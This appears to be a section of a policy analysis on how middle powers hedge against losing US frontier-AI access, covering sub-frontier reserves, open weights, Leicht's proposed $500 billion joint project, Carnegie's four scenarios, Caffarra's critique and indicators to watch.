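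Hedging may also spread by imitation. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a deal between the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, and described a growing group of AI developers in middle powers. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had already led a $2 billion funding round for Mistral. Both deals came before the cut-off. By October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported that more middle powers were recognising the need to cooperate. But countries that worry about the same supplier will make similar plans even if none copies another. Nuclear history does not suggest that imitation is automatic either, since Fuhrmann found that rivals of restrained latent states were less likely to build weapons.

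A supplier that thinks it is losing control might impose stricter conditions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects that a joint middle-power effort would provoke the United States, which could attach conditions to chip licences, demand more control over how cloud customers use its technology, or use security ties to discourage countries from joining. Stricter conditions would give those countries another reason to hedge.

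| Step in the argument | Support so far |
|---|---|
| A fallback keeps customers with the supplier | Fits Japan's nuclear history, but the alliance also explains it |
| A reserve discourages cut-offs | Mostly inference, with some support from Galileo |
| A reserve makes a full rival unnecessary | Mixed, since South Korea started a larger project that still aims below the frontier |
| Hedges put capability beyond the supplier's control | Clear for published weights, partial for chips |
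| Hedges make it easier to leave | Plausible, but no known case of a country leaving |
| One country's hedge prompts others | Hedging has spread, but a shared worry could explain it |
| Restrictions on hedgers cause more hedging | Inference |

Hedging could steady tiered access at some times and weaken it at others. While a reserve is clearly worse than the American product, its owner will keep buying American and use the reserve only in an emergency. If the reserve becomes nearly as good and much cheaper, the owner has little reason to go back to the American product.

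### One hedge with three different effects

Tiered access can last without keeping dangerous capabilities contained or leaving middle powers better off. A single hedge can help with one of these three outcomes and harm another.

Suppose a group of middle powers trains a model that stays four months behind the frontier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast, Leicht considered how the United States would react if the group published the weights. American defenders would know that four months after any dangerous advance, "every terrorist, every non-state actor, every rogue nation" would have it too. American companies would have four months to sell an exclusive product before a free one undercut them. The group could avoid much of this by keeping the weights on its own servers:

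| Question | Weights published | Weights kept on the group's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Does tiered access last? | Less likely, since everyone gets a free substitute | Only members become more independent |
| Does dangerous capability stay contained? | No, after four months | Mostly, unless someone steals the weights |
| Are middle powers better off? | Yes in a cut-off, but with more exposure to attack | Members are, and others get nothing |

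The harm from publishing a model also depends on what is already available. Chinese companies publish models only about three months behind the frontier in general ability and somewhat further behind in hacking, so a European model four months behind would add little danger today. It would add much more if Chinese companies stopped publishing, which is also when middle powers would most want a model of their own.

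Few middle powers have rules for a developer that reached the frontier on their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. This gap matters little while middle-power developers are well behind the frontier, but it would become urgent if a project to build a frontier model succeeded.

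Wider access to dangerous models might eventually lead governments to cooperate. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that states might come to see safety as a shared interest if many people could use AI to damage another country's infrastructure. But this would be a dangerous way to reach an agreement, because the harm might come first.

### What a reserve is worth in four futures

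In October 2026 Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, set out four possible worlds for middle powers. The worlds differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and in the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of cheap substitutes such as open-weight models.

They describe Chokepoint World as having fast progress and a large gap. The positions of the other three worlds in the table are based on their names, and the value of a reserve in each is inferred from those two variables.

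| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What a sub-frontier reserve is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Cheap and almost as good as the original, but seldom needed |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | A good substitute if the government keeps replacing it |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Keeps basic services running and ages slowly, but cannot match the best |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Keeps old services running, with little value against a rival that has frontier AI |

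In Chokepoint World, leading companies learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, so cheap models fall behind. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access. It might still sell some access to allied governments, but the public would get much less. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. A reserve would then lose value every month, and practicing the switch to it would not help.

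A reserve is cheapest and works best where a government is least likely to need it. In Chokepoint World, where a cut-off is most likely, it protects tax and hospital services but not the military. A reserve may strengthen a country's bargaining position most in Tiered Access, because the United States would have something worth withholding and slow progress would give the country time to improve its substitute.

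The two variables are linked, as the Carnegie study acknowledges. The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If progress doubled in speed, a model three months behind would trail the frontier by as much as a model six months behind does today. Open-weight models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the frontier premium grew.

At the end of 2026, which scenario fit best depended on the task. Office work looked most like Transform or Die, because the lag was small and progress was fast. Hacking was closer to Chokepoint World, because the lag was longer and the American government had already restricted access over hacking concerns.

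Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts possible futures differently, by whether AI models become interchangeable and how much capital a company needs to compete. In "Generic AI", models are interchangeable and cheap to make, like medicines whose patents have expired. In "Brent Crude AI", they are interchangeable, but only huge companies can afford to produce them. Losing one supplier would then hurt a country less, though it would still depend on a handful of them. "Specialized Frontiers" has many leading models for different niches, so a single general reserve would leave gaps. "Big AI", where increasing scale keeps yielding gains, resembles Chokepoint World.

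### From import contracts to a $500 billion project

Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, has argued for several strategies, and their order shows how the cut-off changed the debate. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* (2025), he advised middle powers to find a bottleneck, an industry that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and build their economic and foreign policy around it.

On 6 February 2026 Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, made the case for buying frontier AI under long-term national contracts. He argued that firms with inferior AI would lose to better-equipped competitors, and that middle powers could not build the best models themselves. They should therefore work out which risks they faced as importers:

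| Risk | What the supplier does | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gouged | Raises prices or sells a weaker product | The ability to change suppliers |
| Pinched | Rations scarce computing power | Data centres in several countries, including some at home |
| Cut off | Ends access | Secure national systems for defence, and a trailing developer as a shared fallback |

The table shows the strength of Leicht's approach, since many customers will face a price rise, and competition between suppliers deals with that far more cheaply than a national model would. He also warned that governments with a national champion tend to protect it by forcing ministries and companies to use something worse, which is a real danger for South Korea and France. His approach is weak against a cut-off, because a contract cannot stop the supplier's government from ordering the supplier to break it. Leicht accepted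 that importers could not avoid this risk entirely.

A week later, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. On 3 March, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Leicht proposed in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that other democracies offer American developers better conditions. He thought such offers could give the developers a hedge and create a counterweight to Washington, though he did not expect a whole company to move. By 13 May, in "Cut Off", an essay listed on his blog *Threading the Needle*, he was predicting that access to AI would be scarce and selective.

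The order against Anthropic came a month later. Within days Leicht published *The Moonshot*, which set out what a serious attempt to reach the frontier would take. The idea was not new. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, had already proposed a frontier partnership of mid-sized economies, on the grounds that none of them could overcome the American lead alone. Leicht added a budget:

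| Item | Cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power before the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht says these are rough guesses. The project would need about 3 million chips, 30 times as many as one planned EU gigafactory. He thought it might have a frontier model within two years of its launch. He also thought the EU, Canada and Australia were the most likely founders, because Britain, Japan and South Korea rely too heavily on American security guarantees.

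The chips would come from Nvidia, so the United States could stop the project at the start by blocking them. Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond by withholding what American companies need to make more chips, such as ASML's machines. He calls this a highly risky bet. It would also use up the coalition's best bargaining tools before the coalition had a model.

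His objection to cheaper plans bears directly on AI latency. He argues that if the United States restricts access to frontier models, a model that trails them won't make up for the loss, and that if access stays open, a country would do better to import. In either case, a domestic sub-frontier model looks like a waste of money.

The argument leaves out what happened in June 2026, when access closed for less than three weeks and then reopened. A sub-frontier model is useful during a short interruption and for work that doesn't need a frontier model. Leicht accepts the use for less demanding work and has no objection to such models if governments can encourage them without a huge project. But a country can prepare for a short interruption by downloading someone else's weights, so his argument is stronger against training a sub-frontier model at home than against keeping one in reserve.

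Leicht's essay concludes that the joint project will probably not happen. In the interview, recorded on 19 June, he told Reed (2026) that he still preferred to combine American models with allied manufacturing and supply chains. He would turn to the joint model only if that strategy failed, and he estimated that each six-month delay would add about $100 billion to the price. He also called every option short of a frontier model a hedge, but allowed that a country with enough hedges would probably "end up fine".

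By October he had moved further towards industry. In his essay "Alliance Engine", he proposed that American developers supply the models and European manufacturers supply data and expertise. He still preferred to work with the United States after the cut-off, but he took more seriously the possibility that Washington would make this impossible.

### Leverage, alignment and Caffarra's objection

According to the Carnegie study, supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Control of an essential input might prevent a cut-off, whereas a reserve only limits the damage from one. Examples of such leverage are South Korea's memory chips and ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines.

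ASML is also the best evidence against relying on leverage. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to *The Moonshot* by guywj (apparently Guy Ward-Jackson), concedes that the company gave Europe almost no leverage in export-control negotiations. It attracted more American pressure, because Washington could retaliate over security, finance or trade. The reply suggests that countries pool their strengths and bargain for access together. Success would save them $500 billion, and if the bargaining failed for other reasons, they could use the same coalition to build a frontier model.

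Trying the plans in this order is sensible, but both depend on the coalition staying together. The United States could offer one member a better deal, and that member might well accept. Nuclear history offers little guidance because Japan and South Korea each bargained with Washington alone.

Aligning with one power avoids that problem. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists it among four strategies for middle powers, along with specialising in part of the supply chain. The best argument for it comes from Forethought, a research group, which suggests that the United States may need its allies to beat China, so they should help in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. This would suit countries whose defence already depends on Washington. But Forethought admits that getting the reward is hard, and asks what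 Britain could realistically do if the United States refused. The UAE made its side of a similar nuclear bargain binding in 2009, and Washington later gave Saudi Arabia better terms.

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks talk of leverage misleads Europe. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) answered Leicht's "Alliance Engine" by asking who would control the combined system once a factory had built its production around an American model. She expects the developer to capture most of the value, and describes the plan as dependency "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". In her view, Europe would have given away the industrial data that was supposed to provide its leverage. She wants Europe to build its own technology instead.

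In November, Caffarra also argued in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* against the idea that Europe should make almost any concession for frontier access, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. The argument is a useful warning about deals that give the supplier something permanent in return for access it can withdraw.

Leicht would reply that integration makes each side depend on the other. That should depend on the contracts. A manufacturer that keeps its data and can replace the model within weeks has real bargaining power, but one that has rebuilt its machines around a single supplier is in the position Caffarra describes. Her alternative is also difficult, because Europe would need many years and foreign chips to build a full technology stack. In the meantime, a stored open-weight model that a factory has already tested could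 let it change suppliers.

### Signs to watch

The argument that hedging steadies tiered access would be stronger if the United States offered hedgers better terms, such as a promised notice period before a cut-off, published tests for restricting a model, or more limited measures. Rasser (2026) called for an intermediate option in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Washington's programme to promote exports of complete AI systems is weaker evidence. According to NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons*, it would give approved American providers faster export licences, financing and help with sales, which makes buying easier but does not guarantee continued supply.

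New restrictions would show that Washington sees hedging as a threat. The closest example so far is a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. According to Brookings, the draft said that governments could not combine Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint middle-power project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

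How hedgers respond to a restriction would matter more than the restriction itself. South Korea cancelled its French reprocessing plant in 1976 when the United States threatened their alliance. Restrictions may preserve tiered access if today's hedgers give way as South Korea did, but they will weaken it if hedgers buy from China or pool their resources.

| Sign | Argument it favours | Another possible explanation |
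|---|---|---|
| Countries with reserves get better guarantees than those without | Steadying | They are closer allies or bigger customers |
| Countries with reserves keep buying American models | Steadying | Nothing else is good enough |
| Governments move important services to their reserves permanently | Weakening | Open models have become cheaper |
| Countries start joint projects after a neighbour's hedge succeeds | Weakening | They fear the same supplier |

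Some joint projects already have dates. The first EU gigafactories should open in mid-2028. Japan's Noetra, which is funded by 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and industry, plans a general model around fiscal 2028. Brookings suggests that other governments could build a first joint project around Noetra. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even a successful project could leave its members dependent on the United States. The share of computing power that can run without new American parts would measure independence better than the number of projects.

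Another cut-off would provide the clearest evidence. If countries with reserves returned to American models afterwards while unprepared countries looked for other suppliers, hedging would have steadied tiered access. If the countries with reserves were the ones that stayed away, that would support the argument that hedging weakens it.
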